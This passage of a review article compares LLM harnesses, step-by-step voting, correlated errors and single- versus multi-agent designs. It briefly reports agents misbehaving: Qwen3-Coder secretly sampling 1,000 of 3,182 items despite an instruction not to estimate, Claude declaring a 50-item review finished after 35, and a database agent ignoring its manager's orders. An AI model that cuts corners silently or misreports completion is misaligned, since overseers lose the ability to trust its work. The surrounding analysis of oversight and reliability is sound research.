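where L is the length of the correct rule's description in bits and n is the number of training examples. A model that reads the full record can learn to find the relevant part and ignore the rest. Yang and colleagues prove that this lengthens the description by at most a constant factor plus a constant. So on familiar kinds of task, isolation offers at most a modest advantage.

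On unfamiliar tasks the advantage can be much larger. For example, the full record may contain an earlier number that happened to equal the final answer in every training example. "Copy that number" can be shorter to describe than the correct rule, so the model may learn it instead. Yang and colleagues prove that if a learned rule is shorter than every rule that uses only the relevant part of the record, Π(x), it must fail on some subproblem from training once the surrounding text changes. A model that receives only Π(x) can't learn this kind of shortcut.

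They tested this with small models that learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions with single-digit answers. Both kinds of model trained on the same calculations, whose full records were up to 595 tokens long.

| Length compared with the training limit | Separate contexts | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5–2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
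| 3–5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On the longest records, the model that read everything did about as well as guessing a digit. In a second test, Yang and colleagues planted a number that the models could copy. When that number no longer matched the correct answer, the model that read everything still answered with the planted number 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time. The model with separate contexts was right 87.3% of the time.

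This only partly supports the "locally in-distribution" explanation, because the guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training. Yang and colleagues also trained their models on calculations already split correctly into subproblems, while an RLM has to work out the split itself. An RLM's root also still reads its own earlier code and output, so it could learn shortcuts from those.

### Training a model to use external structure

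RLM-27B relies on both training and the software around the model, so it doesn't fit the division between the two approaches. It was trained to write programs for a particular harness, and without that harness's Python session it would have nowhere to run them.

The average scores show how closely the harness and the model depend on each other. The same harness raised Qwen3.8-27B's average by 15.6 points and lowered Qwen3-30B's by 7.3. Training Qwen3.8-27B with the harness fixed added another 12.4 points. Either gain might differ with a different model or harness. Zhang and colleagues did not train Qwen3.8-27B to solve the made-up tasks without the harness, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain from training depended on it.

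This affects which parts of a harness are likely to last as models improve. Training can make some parts unnecessary, but here it made the harness more useful because the model became better at using it. Also, if an input of ten million tokens does not fit in the context window, even a more capable model would need it stored elsewhere and would have to read it in parts.

### Control over a program that nobody approved

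An RLM leaves much more for a person to inspect than a long chain of thought does. The record can include the root's code, the text passed to each sub-call, the replies and the value of every variable. In Qwen3-Coder's failed run, a reader can find the list of pairs and see that the final answer didn't come from it.

In another of its runs, the task was to find which of two categories was more common among 3,182 questions, with an explicit instruction not to estimate. Qwen3-Coder wrote a loop that stopped after 1,000 questions. It gave the right answer, so checking only the answer would have missed the problem, but it was visible in a single line of the code.

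But somebody would have to read that line, and an RLM has no complete program to read beforehand. The root writes each piece of code after seeing the results of the previous one. It may write different code on the next run, so testing the code from one run doesn't show that the next run's code will be correct. A developer's fixed loop over all 3,182 questions would need checking only once.

The harness can still impose limits that apply to any program, such as a maximum number of turns, tokens or levels of sub-calls. It can also run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to other systems. These measures limit the cost and possible damage, but they don't ensure that the program reads all of its input. In their original paper on RLMs, Zhang and colleagues describe the best ways of adding guardrails as "highly underexplored".

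A commercial version makes approval easier by having the model write the whole script first. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature in which Claude writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of agents in parallel. According to Anthropic's documentation, the script holds the loops, branching and intermediate results, and only the final answer enters Claude's context.

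Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives the reasons for this design. In one long context, Claude might address 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declare the job finished. Instructions such as "don't do X" can also disappear when the harness summarises the conversation. Anthropic's main success story is converting the software Bun from one programming language to another, which produced about 750,000 lines of code in eleven days and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. The example is the vendor's own and includes no comparison with an ordinary agent loop.

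The first time a workflow starts, Claude Code shows the user what will run and asks for confirmation. Users can set a token budget, and an organisation's administrators can turn the feature off. A reviewer can check from the script that every file will go to an agent and that a second agent will review the result, but can't tell from it what hundreds of agents will do with those files. Someone who wants a quick answer may also approve the script without reading it.

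Users can also save a script and run it again. People can then test, correct and share it, much as they would a program written by a developer. But Anthropic suggests that users who want more flexibility tell Claude to treat a saved script as a template. Claude may then change steps that someone has already checked.

A stricter approach limits what the model can write. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) proposes a version of the RLM that replaces free-form code with a small library of tested operations, such as splitting a text, applying the same step to every part, filtering the parts and combining the results. A small trusted program runs these operations and calls the model only on short pieces of text. Once the program has chosen how to divide the input, it can calculate the maximum number of calls in advance. This approach is less flexible, because a developer has to add any operation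 a task needs that isn't in the library.

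## Can checking every small step make a very long task reliable?

Checking every small step can make a very long task reliable, but only if the right answer to each step is the model's most likely answer and repeated attempts rarely make the same mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a harness that had a small, cheap model make more than a million consecutive moves in a puzzle without an error. The researchers gave the model the method for solving the puzzle.

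### How errors accumulate

Small error rates compound over a long task. If each of s steps succeeds independently with probability p and nothing corrects mistakes, the whole task succeeds with probability pˢ. At p = 0.99, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 0.004% of the time. To have an even chance of completing a million-step task, a model could make only about one error in every 1.4 million steps.

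The same arithmetic is one reason to let a program choose the steps. But the formula assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. A coding agent can often see a failed test and fix the mistake, so the formula may overstate how quickly such agents fail.

### The three parts of MAKER

In the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In an earlier study that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading models could reliably write out the whole solution only up to five or six disks. MAKER's puzzle had 20 disks and needed 1,048,575 moves.

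MAKER splits the task into single moves. Each call gives the model the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns one move and the resulting position. The harness passes that move and position to the next call, which receives none of the earlier history.

For each move, the harness calls the model several times and counts identical answers as votes. It accepts an answer as soon as that answer has k more votes than any other.

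The harness also discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and calls the model again to replace them. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model assumed it could move disk 2 while disk 1 was on top of it, then repeated the same arguments until it reached the token limit.

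### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer k votes ahead and contains n wrong votes, it contains n + k right ones, so its probability is pⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ. Switching every vote to the other answer produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k votes, and the probability of that sequence is (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏpⁿ.

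The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever n is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a mirror image of this kind, so the same ratio holds for the vote as a whole:

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power s gives the chance of completing the whole task. The table shows the results for a million steps at p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of error per step | Chance of a million correct steps |
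|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each increase of one in the required lead, k, makes an error about 99 times less likely but adds only about one call per step. Raising k from 3 to 4 therefore increases the chance of success from 36% to 99% with about a third more calls. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

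### Why splitting is not enough by itself

If the chance of getting each step right, p, stays the same, splitting a task into a million calls doesn't change pˢ, the chance of getting all s steps right. Splitting may raise p, because each call has a shorter prompt, but it doesn't correct errors. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), which proposes a harness for combining unreliable models, therefore recommends adding a check wherever a task is split.

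Small steps make such checks practical. The answers are short enough for a program to compare exactly, and when the model is 99% accurate on each step, nearly all of them match. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be entirely correct, so the harness would need tens of thousands of attempts before two correct ones agreed. In Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. With one step per call, it grows only in proportion to s ln s, where s is the number of steps in the task. Voting on each step also stops most errors before later steps build on them.

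### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on random samples of moves. Small models without built-in reasoning made about as few errors as some of the more advanced reasoning models, and error rates stayed stable as the number of disks increased.

They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and set k = 3, aiming for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle. By the formula, a lead of three is enough to reach that target if the model gets fewer than about 0.36% of moves wrong. The run needed at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

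MAKER got every move right. One run can't show how often the system would succeed, but the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of voting, much as the theory predicted.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model misread which end of a list represented the top of a peg and moved disk 13 onto disk 2, which is illegal. One answer recorded disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and another at the top, so the harness counted them as different candidates. This split the wrong votes and made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead. A few lines of code could have rejected the move, but the harness checked only the form of the answer, such as whether all 20 disks were present.

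### When most attempts are wrong

As with self-consistency, extra votes reduce accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If p is 0.4 and all wrong votes give the same answer, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The player must swap two rows of n coloured pieces by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, they gave the model the strategy and the current position in each call, and it returned one move and the next position. They used voting with a lead of three but no red-flagging.

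Most moves were easy, but the models got a few of them wrong more than half the time. A typical mistake by o4-mini was to leave out one piece when copying a long row of identical ones. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might help, though they did not test this.

The proposed remedy, LEAD, uses ordinary votes until the model's answers disagree. The model then plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the harness chooses the current move by a vote among these plans. Starting from an earlier position can help with a hard move. GPT-5.2 got one such move right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. The table shows how often each method solved the puzzle.

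| Model and puzzle | Single steps | Single steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 143 moves | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 168 moves | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 195 moves | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 255 moves | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 288 moves | 4% | 96% | 100% |

With GPT-5.2, voting failed completely on the 255-move puzzle but almost always worked on the longer one, so a task's length doesn't reliably predict whether voting will work. One bad step is enough to ruin the run, and that step may not show up in the average error rate.

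LEAD used 7.0 million tokens per attempt on the 195-move puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. It can also miss a hard step if all the first votes are for the same wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of first votes to 70 on the largest puzzles to make this less likely.

### Attempts that fail together

The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a similar voting system for businesses, justifies this assumption by using different random seeds and sampling temperatures for each call. But changing the seed doesn't remove a misunderstanding the model has learned.

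*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting in a mathematics competition, gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated ones is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and adding more attempts can never raise that number above 3.3. In the same study, giving each attempt a different strategy did not solve this problem.

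Meyerson and colleagues found some evidence that errors were independent. When they ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict, especially when the analysis kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers, known as red-flagging, mattered mainly because it removed some of these shared errors.

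Even rare shared errors can make a million-step task fail. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, consider a simple case in which all the answers to a step are copies of a single attempt with probability ρ, and are independent otherwise. Voting then can't reduce the error per step below ρ(1 − p). If p = 0.99 and ρ is only 0.001, that minimum is one error in 100,000 steps, and a million-step task would succeed less than 0.005% of the time, however large k was.

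Using several models may help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different moves. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

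*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between different open-weight models. It calculated that if an agent is right 80% of the time, even an unlimited number of voters would leave between 21% and 90% of its errors, depending on the correlation. These results don't rule out voting on simple, mechanical steps, but developers need to measure shared errors on their own task before relying on the formula.

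### Using a check instead of a vote

A program that can test an answer directly may be far more useful than extra votes. By Aksu's rule, when a check accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by β/α, where β is the fraction of right answers the check accepts and α is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts.

Suppose a model is right 55% of the time and a check accepts right answers six times as often as wrong ones. An answer that passes two such checks has a 98% chance of being right, if the checks' errors are independent. By the voting formula, an answer would need a lead of 19 votes to be as reliable, which would take about 180 votes on average. Aksu tested the rule only in a simulation, so the example shows how much a good check could help but doesn't establish how good real checks are.

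*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) develops a more general theory based on error-correcting codes, which recover lost data by adding checks on groups of bits. The theory represents a task as a set of yes-or-no claims, such as "this step of the proof is valid", and each check covers several of them.

If a check on three steps of a proof fails and the first two steps are known to be valid, the flaw must be in the third, even if the agent assigned to that step gave no answer. If the check passes, it confirms all three steps at once. The theory predicts what share of claims such a network will eventually settle, and identifies clusters that more rounds of messages will never settle.

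In this theory, agents can abstain, checks can return no result and messages can get lost, but any verdict that arrives is correct. This is a reasonable approximation for a program that checks formal proofs. The theory doesn't cover confident wrong answers or errors that several agents share, so it can't explain when voting among models will be reliable.

### What the next step needs to know

Even after a correct vote, the next step can fail if it lacks information it needs. In the Towers of Hanoi, the harness can pass on everything the next call needs in a few lines. Each call needs the previous move as well as the positions of the disks, because the strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk and moving another one.

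Anchan and Sen use the term "handoff tax" for the accuracy lost when one agent hands its work to another. If each handoff has a one-in-a-million chance of losing something essential, a million-step task can succeed at most about 37% of the time, even with perfect voting.

Anchan and Sen tested handoffs by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, keep the running balance of a ledger. A transaction could release money that an earlier one had put on hold, identifying the hold only by its ID, so an agent taking over would need a note of the amount. They measured how much accuracy fell as the history grew and how much each handoff reduced accuracy. From these figures, they predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at about ten transactions. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within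 nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They did not test the shorter ledgers on which they expected the single agent to do better.

Their model also gives an approximate best number of steps per agent when there is no voting:

m ≈ √(2h/a)

Here h is the loss at each handoff and a is the extra loss per step from carrying one more step of history. For example, if h = 0.02 and a = 0.002, each agent should handle four or five steps. Splitting a task into single steps works best when handoffs lose almost nothing, as in MAKER.

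### Who divides up the task

MAKER's prompt contains the complete strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move with another disk. A short program could follow these rules without any model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out many steps reliably. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the announcement from Cognizant, where most of them work, describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan".

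They also tried a version in which the model divides up the task itself. Some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers. Others vote on the proposals, because two good proposals may not match word for word. The process repeats up to a fixed depth. Using gpt-4.1-mini, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of the six-digit pairs. This goes further than following a supplied plan, but multiplication still has a standard procedure and one correct answer.

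Research mathematics often has no known procedure to follow. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness in which a model divides a proof strategy into subproblems and lists which ones depend on others. If the plan needs revision, the model receives the earlier version and the verifiers' feedback. The model's instructions call for substantial subproblems and include the line "Avoid tiny bookkeeping steps", which is the opposite of MAKER's approach. Exact-match voting would help little with these larger subproblems.

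## Does external structure beat the same model working alone?

External structure can beat the same model working alone, but much of the measured advantage comes from extra computation, information or test results that the lone model did not get. In the study that comes closest to changing only whether the model or a fixed program chooses the next step, average accuracy was nearly the same, but the fixed program used far fewer tokens.

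### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test gives both sides the same model, tools, information and token budget, and then changes one part of the harness. Many published comparisons change several things at once. They often concern multi-agent systems, which are harnesses that divide a task among agents with different roles, sometimes all running on one model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) points out that these comparisons often give the two sides different prompts, tools or budgets, so the result may come from those differences instead of the division of work. In the paper's own experiments, which kept all three the same, the effect of adding agents ranged from an 80.8% relative improvement on financial analysis to a 70.0% relative decline on a planning game, so a fair result on one kind of task is weak evidence about another.

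The comparison also needs to be fair to the model working alone. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that workflows built from small models solved 89.1% of a set of navigation puzzles on average, while a stronger model working alone solved 10.0%. But the stronger model had only one attempt at each puzzle. For workflows in which every agent runs on the same model, *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) suggests a better baseline, in which a single agent plays all the roles in turn within one conversation.

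A weak fixed workflow can likewise make a new controller look good. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore also tested stronger versions of the fixed workflow. Adding a second search raised the workflow's score only from 0.163 to 0.170 and nearly doubled its running time.

Matching token budgets requires deciding which tokens to count. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Several agents often have to read the same instructions, so a limit on total tokens would mostly penalise them for that repetition. Yang and Shi instead limited output tokens, including hidden reasoning, and made all the agents in a system share one budget. This method counts what the models write but not the extra reading.

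If a harness outperforms the same model working alone, there are at least five possible causes. It may have used more computation, had more information, received feedback from outside the model (such as test results), kept useful state between calls, or controlled the order of steps better. Each cause needs its own comparison. For example, an experiment on stored state would give both sides the same number of calls and the same test results, but let only one side keep its notes.

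### COBOL to Python with two controllers

Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, compared two versions of a system that translates programs into Python from COBOL, a decades-old language that banks and governments still depend on. They aimed to change only the controller, so both versions had the same models, prompts, tools and source programs. In one version, a fixed program applied, validated and tested the model's code in a set order, with set rules for retries. In the other, the model chose the tools, their order, when to retry and when to stop.

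The source programs came from a standard COBOL test suite and averaged about 1,200 lines. Lwin and Kumar ran each translation repeatedly and compared its output with the original program's. In the table, accuracy is the average share of test cases with the right output. The "bad run" column gives the 5th percentile of accuracy across repeated runs, averaged over programs.

| Model | Controller | Accuracy | Runs passing every test | Accuracy in a bad run |
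|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed program | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% |
| | Model | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed program | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% |
| | Model | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Fixed program | 96.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% |
| | Model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 94.1% |

The fixed program was slightly more accurate on average and in bad runs, but more of the model-directed version's runs passed every test. Both can be true because the model-directed version got more test cases wrong when it failed. A run that passes every test has an accuracy of 100%, so if both averages cover the same runs, failed runs got 65–70% of the test cases right with the fixed program and 43–56% with the model-directed version. On these figures, someone who discards any translation that fails a test should prefer the model-directed version, while someone who plans to repair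 failed translations by hand might prefer the fixed program.

The difference in token use was much larger. On the hardest groups of programs, the model-directed version often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, while the fixed program used about 400,000 to 700,000. Overall, the fixed program used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. Lwin and Kumar deliberately changed only the controller, but the amount of computation changed with it. The model-directed version's extra successes may come from its extra retries, and Lwin and Kumar did not test a fixed program that was allowed to use as many tokens.

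The small differences in accuracy are uncertain because Lwin and Kumar do not report confidence intervals or how many times they ran each program. Some of their test counts also look wrong. For the numeric programs, the Python translations passed 4,390 test cases, although the original COBOL version had only 4,369, and the Python totals do not match the rows above them.

The task also suits a fixed program because its stages are known and tests can check the result. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern when a model had to write the fixed program itself. Models were given 650 business procedures that used services such as Slack and Salesforce, each with several sets of inputs. In one version, the model wrote a complete program before seeing any input, which then ran without further calls to the model. In the other, the model chose one step at a time.

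For every model, choosing one step at a time was more accurate than writing a program in advance, by 8.5 percentage points with Claude Opus 5 and by 40.7 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also took 23 times as many calls and 3.6 times as many output tokens on the three models for which Liu and colleagues compared usage. The two methods differ in the information available as well as in the controller, because only the step-by-step model receives the actual input and the result of each action. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the whole accuracy gap to feedback during the run.

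### A manager, workers and shared files

*GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi et al., 2026) reports much larger gains from a harness in which one model acts as both the manager and its workers. Each call starts with a fresh context, and files carry the plan, notes and current solution from one call to the next.

The manager first writes a short plan and a list of tasks. A worker then lists possible approaches and pitfalls in the notes, without writing a solution. The manager picks one task, and a new worker carries it out and rewrites the solution and notes. The harness runs the solution on the problem's sample tests where it can and reports the result to the manager. If a test fails, the manager can't declare the problem finished. The cycle repeats up to ten times.

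Gao and colleagues compared this with a single call to the same model on 100 recent, hard programming-contest problems. They ran each version five times.

| Model | Single call | Manager and workers | Increase in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | 2.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | 2.9 times |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | 2.0 times |
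| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | 4.4 times |

All five gains are too large to be due to chance, but they don't show that the manager or the files caused them. The harness used about three times as many output tokens on average and, unlike the single call, could run tests. Gao and colleagues say they did not attempt an equal-token comparison.

Repeated attempts with a test-runner might explain much of the gain, and the study has no such baseline. Suppose Qwen3.8-27B made three independent attempts at each problem, each with a 66.8% chance of success, and a program always picked a correct solution if there was one. The model would then solve 1 − 0.332³, or 96%, of the problems without a manager or shared notes. The true figure would be lower because real attempts at the same problem tend to fail together and sample tests miss some errors.

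The harness could run the sample tests for only 73 of the 100 problems. An older version with no test-runner and a limit of four rounds had mixed results. It raised Claude Opus 5's score from 88% to 95% and left Kimi-K3's at 86%. With reasoning turned off, Kimi-K3 rose from 33% to 76%, while the smaller Qwen3.6-35B fell from 35% to 27%. Each figure comes from a single run, but together they suggest that the structure can help without test results, especially when the model cannot plan before answering. For Kimi-K3, turning on reasoning gave a higher score (86%) than adding the manager (76%).

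The single calls also had a limit of 128,000 output tokens, which Qwen3.8-27B reached in 150 of its 500 attempts. Raising the limit to 250,000 increased its score only to 70.0%, so the limit explains little of the 25.6-point gain. On one problem, the model found the right approach but spent the rest of the 250,000 tokens checking special cases and never wrote a program. In the managed version, the harness saved the same approach in the plan file, and a worker implemented it successfully. Stored state plausibly helped here, but Gao and colleagues selected this example from the runs in which the manager succeeded and the single call failed.

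Saved notes can also pass on a bad decision. On another problem, Qwen3.6-35B considered the optimisation that had worked in its single call, but rejected it as too error-prone and planned a slower method, which a worker then implemented with a bug.

The measured gain also depended on the grader. The benchmark's original grader wrongly rejected many correct programs that read their input in a particular way, and it accepted only one answer to some problems that have several. The manager raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score by 2.8 points with that grader, and by 7.2 points after Gao and colleagues corrected both faults.

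Someone choosing which model to buy may not need an equal-token test. One pass through the 100 problems cost $5.76 with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and the manager, and $61.11 with a single call per problem to the more expensive Claude Fable 5. They scored 93.0% and 90.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The cheaper model with the harness was better value for this job, whatever caused the gain.

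### One agent or several on the same thinking budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and several agents the same thinking budget. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. The agents used no tools.

The single agent could spend the whole budget in one call, while the workers in each of the five multi-agent designs shared the same budget. One design passed the work along a chain of workers. In another, two agents answered separately and then criticised each other's answers. A third collected separate answers and had a judge pick one. The table gives the average accuracy of these three designs across all the models and both sets of questions.

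| Thinking-token limit | One agent | Chain of workers | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At token limits of 500 or more, the single agent had the best average, though its lead over debate was small at the higher limits. A limit of 100 tokens was too low for either approach to reason usefully.

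These limits are maximums, so the systems did not always use equal numbers of thinking tokens. On one set of questions, with a limit of 10,000, Qwen3-30B used an average of 1,307 tokens alone and 5,571 in the design with a judge, and scored 26.3% both ways. Token use was closer on the other set with a limit of 1,000, where the single agent used 916 tokens and scored 26.0%, and the chain of workers used 907 and scored 22.9%.

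There were exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone on the harder questions with a limit of 5,000 tokens. But Google's software treats the limit as a guide, and Gemini tended to produce more visible reasoning when Tran and Kiela split the work over several calls. A prompt telling the single agent to compare several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so at least part of debate's advantage probably came from extra thinking.

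Tran and Kiela explain the general result with information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that one agent passes to another. If the messages depend only on C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Passing on a message can lose information about the answer but can't add any. A perfect reader of the full context would therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of the messages.

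But models don't use all the information in their context perfectly. By the same reasoning, a chain of thought adds no information beyond the question, yet it clearly helps models answer. A short message may leave out some of the context and still make the important part easier to use. The inequality also doesn't apply if a worker adds new information, such as a web page or a test result.

Tran and Kiela made the context harder to use by damaging the model's reasoning before it gave its final answer. When they replaced 30% of the reasoning with random tokens, the single agent still did better than the chain of workers, but at 70% the chain was clearly ahead. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics reduced the single agent's lead but did not reverse it. Dividing the work may therefore help when a long record has become badly misleading.

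Their experiment had no tools, files or test results, so it is weak evidence about harnesses that provide them. Yang and Shi tested agents with tools on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer requests under a written policy while another model plays the customer. They compared a single agent with a team made up of a manager, a database operator and a policy adviser. The single agent ran without a token limit, and its token use set the limit on the team's output tokens. Under that limit, the team did worse in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where earlier research predicted that a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times the single agent's typical token use.

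However, the team was badly designed. Its manager never saw the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent deviated from about three quarters of the manager's orders to change data. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run it on the full set of tasks. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that coordination can fail than that a well-designed team would do worse than the same model working alone.

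Extra tokens do not guarantee an improvement either. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 throughout. One workflow beat the single agent by 3.05 points while using 1.27 times as many tokens. The other five did worse than the single agent overall, including one that used 4.34 times as many tokens. In one run of this last workflow on school mathematics problems, discussion among the agents changed 36 correct first answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6. The same workflow gained 22 points on a test of following instructions, so its value depended heavily on the task.

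### A plan, and a check at the end

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested individual parts of a harness on the retail tasks in τ²-bench. They first asked whether a plan helps because of what it contains or just because it adds text to the prompt. They gave some agents a human-written plan for the task and others the same number of words from the store's policy, in random order.

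The real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.15 to 13.36. The comparison covered 265 pairs of runs on 23 tasks with four models. The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones. The shuffled words did no measurable harm compared with adding no text, so the gain wasn't merely the result of confusing control text. Results ranged from a gain of about 13 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo to a small loss for Kimi, and no single model's result was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

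The experiment isolates the effect of the plan's content, but that content may have revealed part of the task. In the published example, a customer wants to exchange a water bottle and a desk lamp. The plan includes instructions to look for a larger bottle and a brighter lamp, a ranking of the customer's preferred power sources for the lamp, and steps to follow if the customer changes the request. Without the plan, an agent would probably have to learn these wishes during the conversation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody recorded what the plans' author could see, though their software checked for some direct copying of hidden information.

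The models had mixed results with plans they wrote themselves. Qwen Turbo scored 17 points higher with its own plan than with shuffled words, but the other three models tended to do worse with their own plans than with the supplied ones. The gain from a human plan therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a model would gain from writing its own.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a final verifier. After the agent finished, the same model read up to eight recent messages, each shortened to 300 characters, and decided whether the task looked complete. It had no access to the database. The verifier rejected 83 of 137 invalid results (61%) but also withheld 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). In a small test on airline tasks, it again rejected 61% of invalid results but withheld 41% of correct ones.

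The table shows the retail results for each part of the harness. "Wrong results accepted" is the share of all runs that ended with the harness accepting a wrong result as complete.

| Added to the basic agent | Correct results | Wrong results accepted | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.9% | 58.3% | 1.4 cents |
| Human-written plan | 48.1% | 50.2% | 1.4 cents |
| Model checks and repairs its work | 36.2% | 57.0% | 2.7 cents |
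| Rules for choosing and ordering tools | 41.9% | 56.8% | 1.5 cents |
| Final verifier | 40.2% | 21.0% | 1.6 cents |
| All of these, plus memory | 35.9% | 18.3% | 7.4 cents |

With the verifier, fewer wrong results go through as finished work. Among the runs that the agents treated as complete, the share of correct results rose from about 41% to 61%. Because the verifier runs after the agent has finished, it can't correct a wrong result or undo a refund or cancellation that the agent has already made.

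The benefits of separate components do not necessarily add up when they are combined. The full harness cost much more than the verifier alone and accepted almost as many wrong results. It also produced fewer correct results than the basic agent, although the harness had fewer runs and the groups are not exactly comparable.

Zhang and colleagues put a value on each part with this formula:

value = V × ΔP + L × ΔF − ΔC

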